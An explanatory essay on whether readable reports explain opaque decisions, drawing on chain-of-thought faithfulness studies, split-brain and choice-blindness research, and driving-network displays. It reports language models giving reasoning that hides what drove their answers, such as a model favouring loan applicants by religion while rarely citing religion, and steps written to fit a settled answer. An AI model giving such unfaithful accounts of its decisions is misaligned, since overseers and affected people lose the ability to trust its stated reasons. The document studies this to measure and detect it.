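# Does a readable report explain the opaque decision it accompanies?

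## How a report can be connected to a decision

Many automated systems produce a decision along with a readable report about it. For instance, a driving model takes in camera images, writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and then outputs a path along which the car slows. The sentence is easy to follow, but a neural network computes the path. The network is a very large collection of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the car brakes. A passenger or a crash investigator must rely mostly on the sentence.

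Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe a driving model's statement that it is braking for a pedestrian as making two claims: that the stated reason contributes to the braking, and that the pedestrian is a cause of it. Either claim can be false without the other being false. The car might brake because the vehicle ahead braked, while the sentence about the pedestrian has no effect. Or the model might write about pedestrians at every crosswalk, whether or not it sees one, and brake because of what it has written. This raises the question of when the readable part explains how the decision came about, which also comes up when people give reasons for their choices.

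A *report* is any readable output that comes with a decision, such as a stated reason, a set of scores for named features or a picture of what the system has detected. The *deciding pathway* is the computation that produces the decision, readable or not. A report is *faithful* if it correctly represents the deciding pathway, and *plausible* if a human reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out this distinction because researchers on language software often confused the two. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the software made the prediction.

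Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings can't show whether a report is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the report. Showing that people work better with reports than without doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better by trusting the answers with nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlighted words played no part in any decision.

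### Four connections

How much a report can reveal depends partly on where it sits relative to the deciding pathway. There are four basic arrangements:

- Sole route: input → report → decision.
- Route with a bypass: input → report → decision, and also input → decision.
- Common source: input → internal information → report, and separately internal information → decision.
- After the fact: input → decision → report.

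These connections are like different arrangements in an office. In the sole route, one clerk fills in a form about an applicant, and a second clerk decides from the form alone. With a bypass, the second clerk has also met the applicant. With a common source, both clerks read the same file, then one decides and the other writes the letter, without talking to each other. In the after-the-fact case, a press officer receives the decision and writes an explanation to fit it.

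In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built a system in which a controller predicted the car's acceleration and change of course. A separate text generator took those two numbers as part of its input and explained the car's behaviour in phrases such as "because the light has turned green". In one version, the generator also used the image regions to which the controller had given weight, so the explanation and the decision shared a source.

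These arrangements determine what would have to go right for a report to be faithful and which experiments could show it going wrong, but none settles by itself whether the report is faithful. A press officer can still report the facts accurately. The sole route looks safest, but it only guarantees that the decision depends on the form. The first clerk might still use handwriting to convey information that no heading on the form mentions, a fault that researchers on image classifiers call leakage.

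Five such experiments are in common use, and they differ a lot in strength: checking whether the report and the decision agree, changing the input factor named in the report, editing the report, removing it, and using it to predict decisions on new inputs.

### A loan screener that agrees with its report

Suppose a lender's program refuses everyone who lives in certain postcodes. Beside each decision it prints a line about the applicant's income, either "below the limit" or "above the limit". The line and the decision both derive from the application form and have no other connection. A thousand applications come in:

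| | Income below the limit | Income above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode (refused) | 275 | 25 |
| Other postcode (approved) | 25 | 675 |

An auditor who compares the printed lines with the decisions finds that they match in 950 out of 1,000 cases, even though the report gives the wrong reason in every case. The 50 mismatches are a clue, but the auditor could easily attribute them to rounding or late paperwork.

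Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when researchers fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one, even a near-perfect imitation "might use completely different features". Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS doesn't. Agreement between the two models' outputs therefore can't establish whether COMPAS uses race.

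An *intervention* tests the connection directly by changing one input, holding the rest fixed and observing what changes. Suppose we rerun the screener on each of the thousand applications with the income moved across the limit and the postcode unchanged. The printed line changes every time, but the decision never does. If we instead keep the income fixed and move the applicant between a listed and an unlisted postcode, the decision flips every time. These two tests are enough to show that the decision depends on the postcode and not on the income. Further cases in which the printed line and the decision agreed could not have shown this, however many there were.

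Something similar happens with real systems. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models (the kind of AI behind chat assistants) in several roles, including loan officer, and compared their decisions on pairs of applications that differed in a single respect. When the only difference was a sentence about religious affiliation, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion in its written reasoning in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as outweighed by other strengths when it approved one application, and as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the other.

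The ratio may well have mattered here too, so changing the factor the report names would not have been enough to find the problem. Someone also had to think of changing a factor that the report left out. The method's practical weakness is that it finds only the influences somebody has thought to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model propose candidate factors, which widens the search but does not make it complete.

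### Editing and removing the report

Changing the input shows which facts affect the decision, but not whether they affect it through the report. To test that, the experimenter has to alter the report itself, and most work of this kind is on language models.

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. Before its final answer, it can write out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*. A *reasoning model* is a language model with extra training to write a long chain of thought before answering. Each new word can depend on all the earlier text, including the question, so the design always allows the answer to depend directly on the question and bypass the written steps. Whether a given model does this on a given task has to be tested.

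Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether the answers of 2023 models depended on their chain of thought. They corrupted the chain of thought, for example by swapping digits, and had the model answer from the corrupted version. Separately, they left the chain of thought intact and added a remark favouring a wrong answer to the instruction. When GPT-3.5-turbo did long additions, corrupting the steps lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while the misleading remark lowered it to 22.8%. The pattern reversed on school word problems, where corrupting the steps lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8% and the remark left it almost unchanged at 74.6%.

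So the same model had close to a sole route on the word problems and close to a common source on the additions. Bao and colleagues describe the latter as explaining instead of reasoning, because the steps fit an answer that the network has already partly settled. The model still wrote those steps before the answer, so the order of writing is not a reliable guide to the order of computation. The models are old now. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlation or Causation* that reasoning models trained by rewarding correct answers came closer to the sole route, though they think any real model most likely mixes reasoning and explaining.

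Edits need controls because a system may react to any odd wording, regardless of its meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also give their driving models a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtract any shift it causes. A change after a single edited run may also be due to chance, since the same language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

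Removing the report is in one respect a weaker test than editing it. If the decision changes, that shows only that the system needed something there. If it doesn't change, the system may never have used the report, or it may have used the report when it was present and redone the work from the input when it was gone. If an experimenter edits the report and the decision changes to match, that is better evidence that the system uses the report. Neither test can distinguish a report that shares a common source with the decision from one written after the fact, because the decision doesn't depend on the report in either case. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to overwrite the decision and see whether the report changes to match.

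### Sufficient, complete, necessary

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put these ideas into a common form. They write P for the prompt (the text given to the model), C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that matters flows along P → C → A. A direct path from P to A is a bypass. They then set three requirements for a chain of thought.

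A report C is *sufficient* if knowing it leaves little uncertainty about the answer A, so that H(A | C) is low. It is *complete* if the prompt P adds almost no information about A once C is known, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. It is *necessary* if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing C changes A. Someone with enough transcripts could estimate sufficiency and completeness, but testing necessity requires intervening on the system.

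These measures can differ widely, as they do for the loan screener. The decision (A) goes 700 to 300, so its uncertainty is 0.88 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Reading the income line (C) reduces this to 0.28 bits, so the line is fairly sufficient. The line's incompleteness is 0.28 bits, because the postcode would remove all the remaining uncertainty, and the line's necessity is zero.

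Language models can also write reasoning steps that their answers hardly depend on. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested the steps that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote when it classified the sentiment of 100 short texts, and scored them at 96% for sufficiency and 14.1% for necessity. When the model was told to state why each step was needed, it wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but necessity rose only to 15.4%.

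Jia and colleagues say that the three properties are logically independent and that a faithful chain of thought needs all of them. They measure sufficiency by the uncertainty of an outside model that reads the chain. For the other two, they either block the answer's access to the prompt or to the chain and compare the resulting answers, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each part of the text. As a check, they tested two models on science questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Four other language models, acting as judges, found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures ranked the two models in that order, but the measure of necessity that blocks access to the chain reversed it. A comparison of two models is weak validation, and Jia and colleagues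 call their measures diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

A correct answer does not show that a report is connected to the decision. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared the dependence between steps that a chain of thought expresses with the dependence that the model's own probabilities reveal. The gap between the two was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the model answered correctly.

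### Explaining a decision, or being some evidence about it

The remaining test leaves the machinery alone. If a report shows what a system goes by, someone who has read it should be better at guessing what the system will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had observers, themselves language models, predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, once with its explanation of the original answer and once without. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

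gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers.

That is real information, but it doesn't show that the explanations are largely faithful. The loan screener's report would also produce a large gain, even though it plays no part in any decision and names the wrong factor. Someone who knows only that most applicants succeed will always guess "approved" and be right in 70% of cases. Someone who trusts the income line will be right in 95%, a gain of 83%. The gain lasts only as long as income and postcode go together. If the lender opens in a city where they are unrelated, again with 30% of applicants below the limit and 30% in listed postcodes, the income line is right 58% of the time and the gain falls to minus 40%.

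Mayne and colleagues guard against part of this by substituting explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. These did slightly worse. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, and the differences across five families ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take the difference as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which may be right. But most of the gain was also available from explanations written by a model with no access to the pathway that produced the decision.

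A report can support two claims about a decision, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. The weaker claim is that the report is some evidence about the decision because it helps people predict what the system will do in cases like those already seen. Tests of agreement and prediction can establish this. The stronger claim is that the report explains the decision. This requires the factors it names to be the ones that made the difference, and showing that takes interventions. Rudin proposed calling reports that meet only the weaker standard "summaries of predictions".

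Which claim matters depends on the reader. A lender who wants to forecast next month's approvals can use the income line as long as the applicants stay similar. An applicant who reads "below the limit", finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same address will be refused again.

The stronger claim can be worth making even if it doesn't hold everywhere. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any report on a complicated model will be faithful in every case, and would rather know how faithful it is for a particular task or region of inputs. For example, it was reasonable to say that GPT-3.5-turbo's written steps explained its answers to school word problems, but there was almost no basis for saying so about long additions.

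## People explaining their own actions and choices

When someone answers "Why did you do that?", the answer is a report on a decision made in a brain that nobody can read. We usually accept the answer as the explanation unless we suspect a lie, but a sincere answer can also be false, which psychologists call *confabulation*. Confabulation is hard to detect in ordinary life because other people don't know the real cause either. Experimenters get around this by controlling part of the cause, so that they know something about the action that the person may not.

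### A shovel for the chicken shed

The most famous cases are people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that patients seemed so little changed after recovery that the brain researcher Roger Sperry began to wonder what the bundle was for. The effects showed up in tests that sent information to one hemisphere at a time.

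Such tests work because each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual scene and mainly controls the opposite hand, while speech usually comes from the left hemisphere. If a picture flashes to the left of the point a patient is looking at, it reaches the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but can't produce speech.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this set-up in the 1970s with a patient, P.S. Their test, which *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes, had four steps:

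1. A picture of a chicken claw went to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a picture of a snow scene to his right.
2. The experimenter asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen.
3. His right hand chose a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel, which matched the snow.
4. The experimenter asked why he had picked each card.

The snow scene had not reached the hemisphere of P.S.'s brain that produces speech, so he should have been able to explain why he chose the chicken but not why he chose the shovel. Instead he said, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

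Half of this answer is probably true, since P.S. had seen the claw and picked the chicken to match. His explanation of the shovel came just as easily and sounds just as sensible, but it leaves out the snow. He knew about the claw and could see which card his left hand had chosen, so he could work out a connection between the two without knowing why the hand had moved.

Results like this one led Gazzaniga and LeDoux to propose that the left hemisphere contains an *interpreter*, a process that produces an explanation of what the person is doing from whatever information reaches it. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes a simpler test that shows the kind of inference this would involve. When a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a saucepan and then one of water, the patient could infer boiling water.

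The hypothesis also applies to people with intact brains. They would explain their actions afterward, by the same process as P.S., but would be right more often because more of the relevant information reaches that process. If so, a listener can't judge whether an explanation is true by how easily the person gives it.

### How divided the patients are

Decades of split-brain research have relied on a small group of patients, which limits what we can conclude from it. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that these patients also differ from one another. Surgeons cut every major connection between the hemispheres in some of them and only the corpus callosum in others. Researchers tested many of them years after the operation, when the patients had had time to adapt to the damage. Surgeons now rarely perform the full operation, so there are few new patients to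 study.

Researchers also dispute how divided split-brain patients are. In the textbook account, a patient says that nothing appeared on the left, then correctly draws the object that appeared there with the left hand. The dispute intensified in 2017, when Yair Pinto and colleagues reported results that didn't fit this account. Their patient could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, with either hand or in words. The patient matched pictures to other pictures better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right, as one would expect if the hemispheres saw separately. But it made no difference whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, so control of the responses seemed largely unified even though perception seemed divided.

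Other researchers offered different explanations. Some information may cross through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz pointed to *cross-cueing*, in which one hemisphere starts a small eye or face movement that gives the other a clue. These explanations could all be true. De Haan and his co-authors come from several sides of this argument but agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two.

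Information about an object's presence and position crosses most reliably. Most patients still can't compare the shapes or identities of objects shown on opposite sides, so P.S. probably still could not have said "snow". But he may well have known that something had appeared on the left. If so, he could have mentioned it when he explained the shovel, but he left it out.

Whether there was one agent or two matters more. If there were two, the one who spoke was explaining a choice the other had made, much as a bystander might. If there was one, a person gave a false reason for his own choice. Only the second case is ordinary confabulation, and we can't tell from the experiment which it was. To find out whether the rest of us also give false reasons for our own choices, researchers had to test people with intact brains.

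### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. They asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. All four pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

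In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. The researchers had chosen some pairs to prompt particular answers. For example, they hoped that learning "ocean–moon" would make students more likely to answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

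When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Their agreement bore little relation to the size of the effect. For some target words, no students reported an influence, while for others, up to 2.4 times as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

People also blamed things that made no difference. Some students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Afterwards, 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

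Nisbett and Wilson also drew on many experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, which had shown that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants always said no.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a decision by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a decision of that kind, rather than by remembering how they reached it. Someone who says "I enjoyed the party because I liked the people there" may have asked why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was at this one. Shoppers explain their preference for a stocking by its knit rather than its place on the table because the knit sounds like a reason to prefer it. In this report's terms, people give the most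 plausible reason, and their explanation is faithful when that reason happens to be the real one.

If that is right, outsiders should be able to guess people's reasons as well as the people themselves can report them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. In some versions the applicant was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each of these five factors had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such factors would influence someone.

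The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects, since everybody knows that good grades make a person seem clever. On the other three ratings, both groups were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report does not by itself show *access* to the deciding pathway, meaning first-hand knowledge of how the decision came about. To show that, the report would have to be more accurate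 than an observer's guess.

This standard is a good one regardless of the experiment, which is weaker than its correlations make it look. Each correlation rests on only five points, one per factor, so a measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true one anywhere from roughly −0.94 to 0.79. The figures are also averages over many readers, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose that spilled coffee makes half of the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and that all the readers know which group they are in. The average effect and the average report are then both zero, so an observer who guesses "no effect" looks as well informed as the readers, although each reader knows something that the observer doesn't.

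Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. The factor that the researchers varied was often only one of several causes. About half of the students who gave a target answer after learning the word pairs would have given it anyway, so "My mother uses Tide" may be a true explanation for them.

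### Reasons for a choice never made

Comparing groups shows that position influenced many shoppers, but not which of them gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who do. In the experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at it.

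Each participant chose between faces in 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had turned down. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time to choose between quite different faces noticed no more than 27%. The overall detection rate rises to at most 26% if it includes people who said in a later interview that they had noticed something. Participants were more likely to detect a swap when they had unlimited time, but not when the faces were less alike.

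Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons can only have come from the wrong photograph. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Other reasons can only have come from the original choice, as when a participant looking at a solemn face said "because she smiled". Many more were too general to assign to either face.

Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. The two kinds were also about equally long, and people failed to give a reason equally often. The raters did find that people questioned their own motives more after a swap, but this happened in only 5% of those explanations.

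Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's line of research, which they say nobody was then pursuing with experiments. The method adds to that research because swapping the photos comes close to overwriting the decision, which tests whether a report shares a source with the decision or was made up afterward. Some people who had chosen a blonde said they chose her for her dark hair, so their report followed the swapped photo. Others praised the smile of a solemn woman, which suggests that some trace of the original decision survived in their report.

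The similarity between real and false explanations shows that a listener can't tell them apart by how confident, detailed or emotional they sound. Johansson and his co-authors mention a more radical reading of their results, that people make up both kinds and truthful reporting is what needs proof. But explanations that sound alike can have different origins. A person might remember why they chose a face when shown the photograph they picked, and improvise only when shown the wrong one.

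The experimenter hands over a photograph the participant did not choose and asks why they chose it. The question contains a false statement, and the participant has no reason to distrust the experimenter. To answer correctly, the participant must first notice the swap, which depends on remembering the face they chose. Someone could have known exactly why they preferred that face and still fail to notice the swap.

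Later work suggests that people judge what they chose partly by the action they took. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report that people rejected, with very high confidence, an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. This changed their later preferences.

### When and how someone asks

*Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), published by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon three years after Nisbett and Wilson's article, offered a way to sort good reports from bad ones. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the moment, because it is still in short-term memory, and that saying it aloud need not change how they think. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two" as they go. An hour later, they will have forgotten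 much of this. If asked "Why did you do it that way?", they may need information they never attended to, in which case they can only infer an answer.

On this view, asking soon after a choice helps only if the person was attending to what the question is about. The shoppers explained their choices moments after making them, so delay can't account for their mistake. But few people examining stockings think about which end of the table they are standing at. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that people might do better if they were interrupted mid-decision or coached in observing their own thoughts.

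In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some of the choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. The interviewer took them back through the moment of choice in detail and avoided asking for general reasons. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of their decision processes, as Nisbett and Wilson claimed, but can access them with the right method.

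The result counts against the view that nothing about the choice was available to report. It doesn't show that the reasons people gave in the interviews were true. Talking about a choice at length could also help someone remember the face, which alone would make a swap easier to spot. To check the reasons, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of what had attracted each person.

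Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), made a broader complaint about the research. They argue that many experiments seem to show unconscious influences only because the researchers measured awareness badly. A fair test, they say, should meet four criteria:

- *Reliability:* things that don't affect the decision, such as a wish to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the answer either.
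- *Relevance:* the question should be about information that the person actually used.
- *Immediacy:* it should come during the decision, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- *Sensitivity:* the person should have the best possible conditions for remembering, such as the same cues that were present when they decided.

Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings study fails on relevance, developing a point that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. Shoppers tended to inspect the pairs one at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper's rule was "if this pair is at least as good as the last one, prefer this one". Each pair is as good as the one before, so each becomes the new favourite, and the shopper ends up with the right-most pair having compared only quality. Position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this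 to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one they saw on Thursday. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

This may well be how the position effect arose. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers hold off on choosing the first items they see. But nobody asked the shoppers whether they compared each pair with the one before, so the rule remains a guess.

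Even if the guess is right, the shoppers' reports were only partly accurate. The shoppers had been judging quality, as they said, but the pair they chose was no better than the others. They were also wrong to deny that position mattered, because rearranging the stockings would have changed which pair they took. Whether their reports count as faithful depends on what we want to know. "Quality" is a good answer to what the shoppers were thinking about, but it wouldn't help a shopkeeper sell a particular pair, whereas putting that pair on the right would.

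*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a related objection, that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, which is what introspection is about. It argues that they also treat introspection as if it were the same as reasoning or looking back. This narrows what the stockings study can show about introspection, but it doesn't make people's explanations more reliable, because when we ask people for their reasons, we often want the causes.

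### People who know what they weighed

Many decisions involve weighing several pieces of information, and researchers can compare how people say they weighed them with how they judged actual cases. They give a person a long series of cases, use statistics to estimate how much each piece of information affected the person's judgements, and then ask the person how much each one mattered. In early studies, the two matched poorly. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation between the stated and estimated weights was only 0.34.

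Part of the problem may have been how the brokers were asked, since they gave their weights once, at the end, while the statistical weights drew on every judgement. People did better when researchers asked them to recognise their own way of judging rather than describe it. In one study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of different doctors' statistical weights and picked the three that seemed most like their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

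Timing also mattered. In a study by David Lagnado and colleagues (2006), people learned to make predictions from several clues and, after every prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. These ratings agreed strongly with the weights the researchers calculated from the predictions. Giving the ratings didn't change how accurately people predicted, which is what Ericsson and Simon would have expected.

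Mismatches can also come from the statistics. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who judges a patient's risk by looking at either weight or blood pressure, because the two usually go together in real patients. In an experiment that separates them, the doctor may switch between them. The statistics then show moderate reliance on each, while the doctor says both are very important. The doctor's report could describe how the doctor decides better than the statistics do.

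In the most thorough study of this kind, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers separately found the weights that best accounted for each person's choices. Someone who nearly always chose the larger home, whatever its other attributes, would get a high weight for size and low weights for everything else.

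In two studies of choices between homes, the average correlation between the weights people said they gave to attributes and the weights that fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86. In a third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, and the correlation was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Leaving out people who used only one attribute lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

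People knew less about how they combined the attributes. The researchers described three common shortcuts, including basing the choice on a single attribute and considering which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported which of these shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The researchers also applied a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, comparing participants' reports with those of observers. Nisbett and Bellows's observers had read a summary of the factors, whereas each observer here saw every choice one participant had made and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers did quite well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, but the participants did clearly better without being paid for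 accuracy. Participants' reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films.

Some of that advantage could come from private knowledge that isn't introspection. A person may know from past experience that they hate small homes, and assume that size mattered this time too. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films did not give more accurate reports, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. The researchers accept that these checks don't rule out the explanation.

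Experts had not expected people to know this much. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the correlation for the weights. Their average guess was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three of them gave. Senior academics were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But their estimate of how many people would report the right shortcuts was almost exactly correct.

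The results probably differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. Participants saw the homes' attributes in a table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Afterwards, they were asked about the same nine attributes, but not about influences outside the table, which Nisbett and Wilson had studied. A person could report perfectly how much size and traffic had mattered to them without knowing that they tended to prefer whichever home they read about last. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by adding subtle visual cues that shift people's choices and seeing whether people can report the shift.

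People's accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Tests of attention and reasoning didn't reliably predict who would be accurate, and neither did questionnaires on which people rated their own insight into themselves. So a person's belief in their own insight is not a good sign that they know their reasons, and the swapped photographs showed the same of confident, detailed explanations.

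The circumstances of a choice are a better guide to whether someone's explanation of it is accurate. Someone who has just chosen a flat from a table of rents and sizes, and says that size mattered most, is probably right. If they view four similar flats in a week, take the last one and say they chose it because it had the best light, there is much less reason to believe them.

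## Displays of what a driving network sees

Some self-driving cars show passengers a picture of the surrounding road, with the vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings that the software has detected. If a pedestrian appears on the screen and the car slows down, passengers will naturally conclude that it slowed for the pedestrian, even though the picture doesn't show why the car slowed. Engineers do much the same when they use such pictures to work out why a car made a mistake.

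In older driving software, this inference was fairly safe. A perception program listed the objects around the car, and a planning program used that list to choose a path, so a screen showing the list showed the information the planner used. Tesla has replaced this design with one neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, explains why in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). The old design was much easier to debug, but some information, such as how uncertain the perception program was, got lost between the two programs. Engineers also struggled to write rules for trade-offs, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or go round it on the wrong side of an empty road.

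Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input contains about two billion *tokens* (small units of data), which the network reduces to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration. The car no longer needs a list of objects between input and output, so engineers who want a screen to show objects have to give the network another output.

### Adding a display to the network

The first part of the network, f, turns the camera images, x, into a long list of numbers, h = f(x), which researchers call a *representation* of the scene. Another part, g, turns h into the driving decision, g(h). To add a display, engineers attach a third part, r, which turns the same h into something readable, r(h). The decision and the display are both computed from h, and neither depends on the other.

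Researchers call such additions *auxiliary outputs*. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) list several in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Some networks label each part of the image by what it shows, or estimate how far away it is. Others predict how nearby road users will move. Tesla's network can also output traffic lights, road boundaries and *occupancy*, meaning which parts of the space around the car contain something.

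Engineers often train the driving and the display together, by adjusting the network to reduce a combined error:

total error = driving error of g(f(x)) + λ × display error of r(f(x))

The driving error might be the difference from what a human driver did, and the display error the difference from a correctly labelled scene. The number λ sets the weight of the display error in the sum. Changes to f affect both errors, so training the display can put information about pedestrians into h. But changes to g affect only the driving error, so the display error does not train g to use that information.

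Engineers can remove r after training, and the car will drive exactly as before. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy describes attaching extra outputs during training, then detaching them when the car is driving and using them only for debugging. Detaching them saves time, which matters because the car has to act within a fraction of a second.

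### The case for displays

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn write that an end-to-end network without intermediate outputs is a black box, which makes it hard to find the source of an error. In a 2025 talk, Elluswamy argues that an end-to-end network can still predict other things, because engineers can prompt the same model for objects, occupancy or traffic lights, or ask it in plain language why it did something. He says these outputs help people interpret what the model understands and give "some guarantees around the safety of the entire system".

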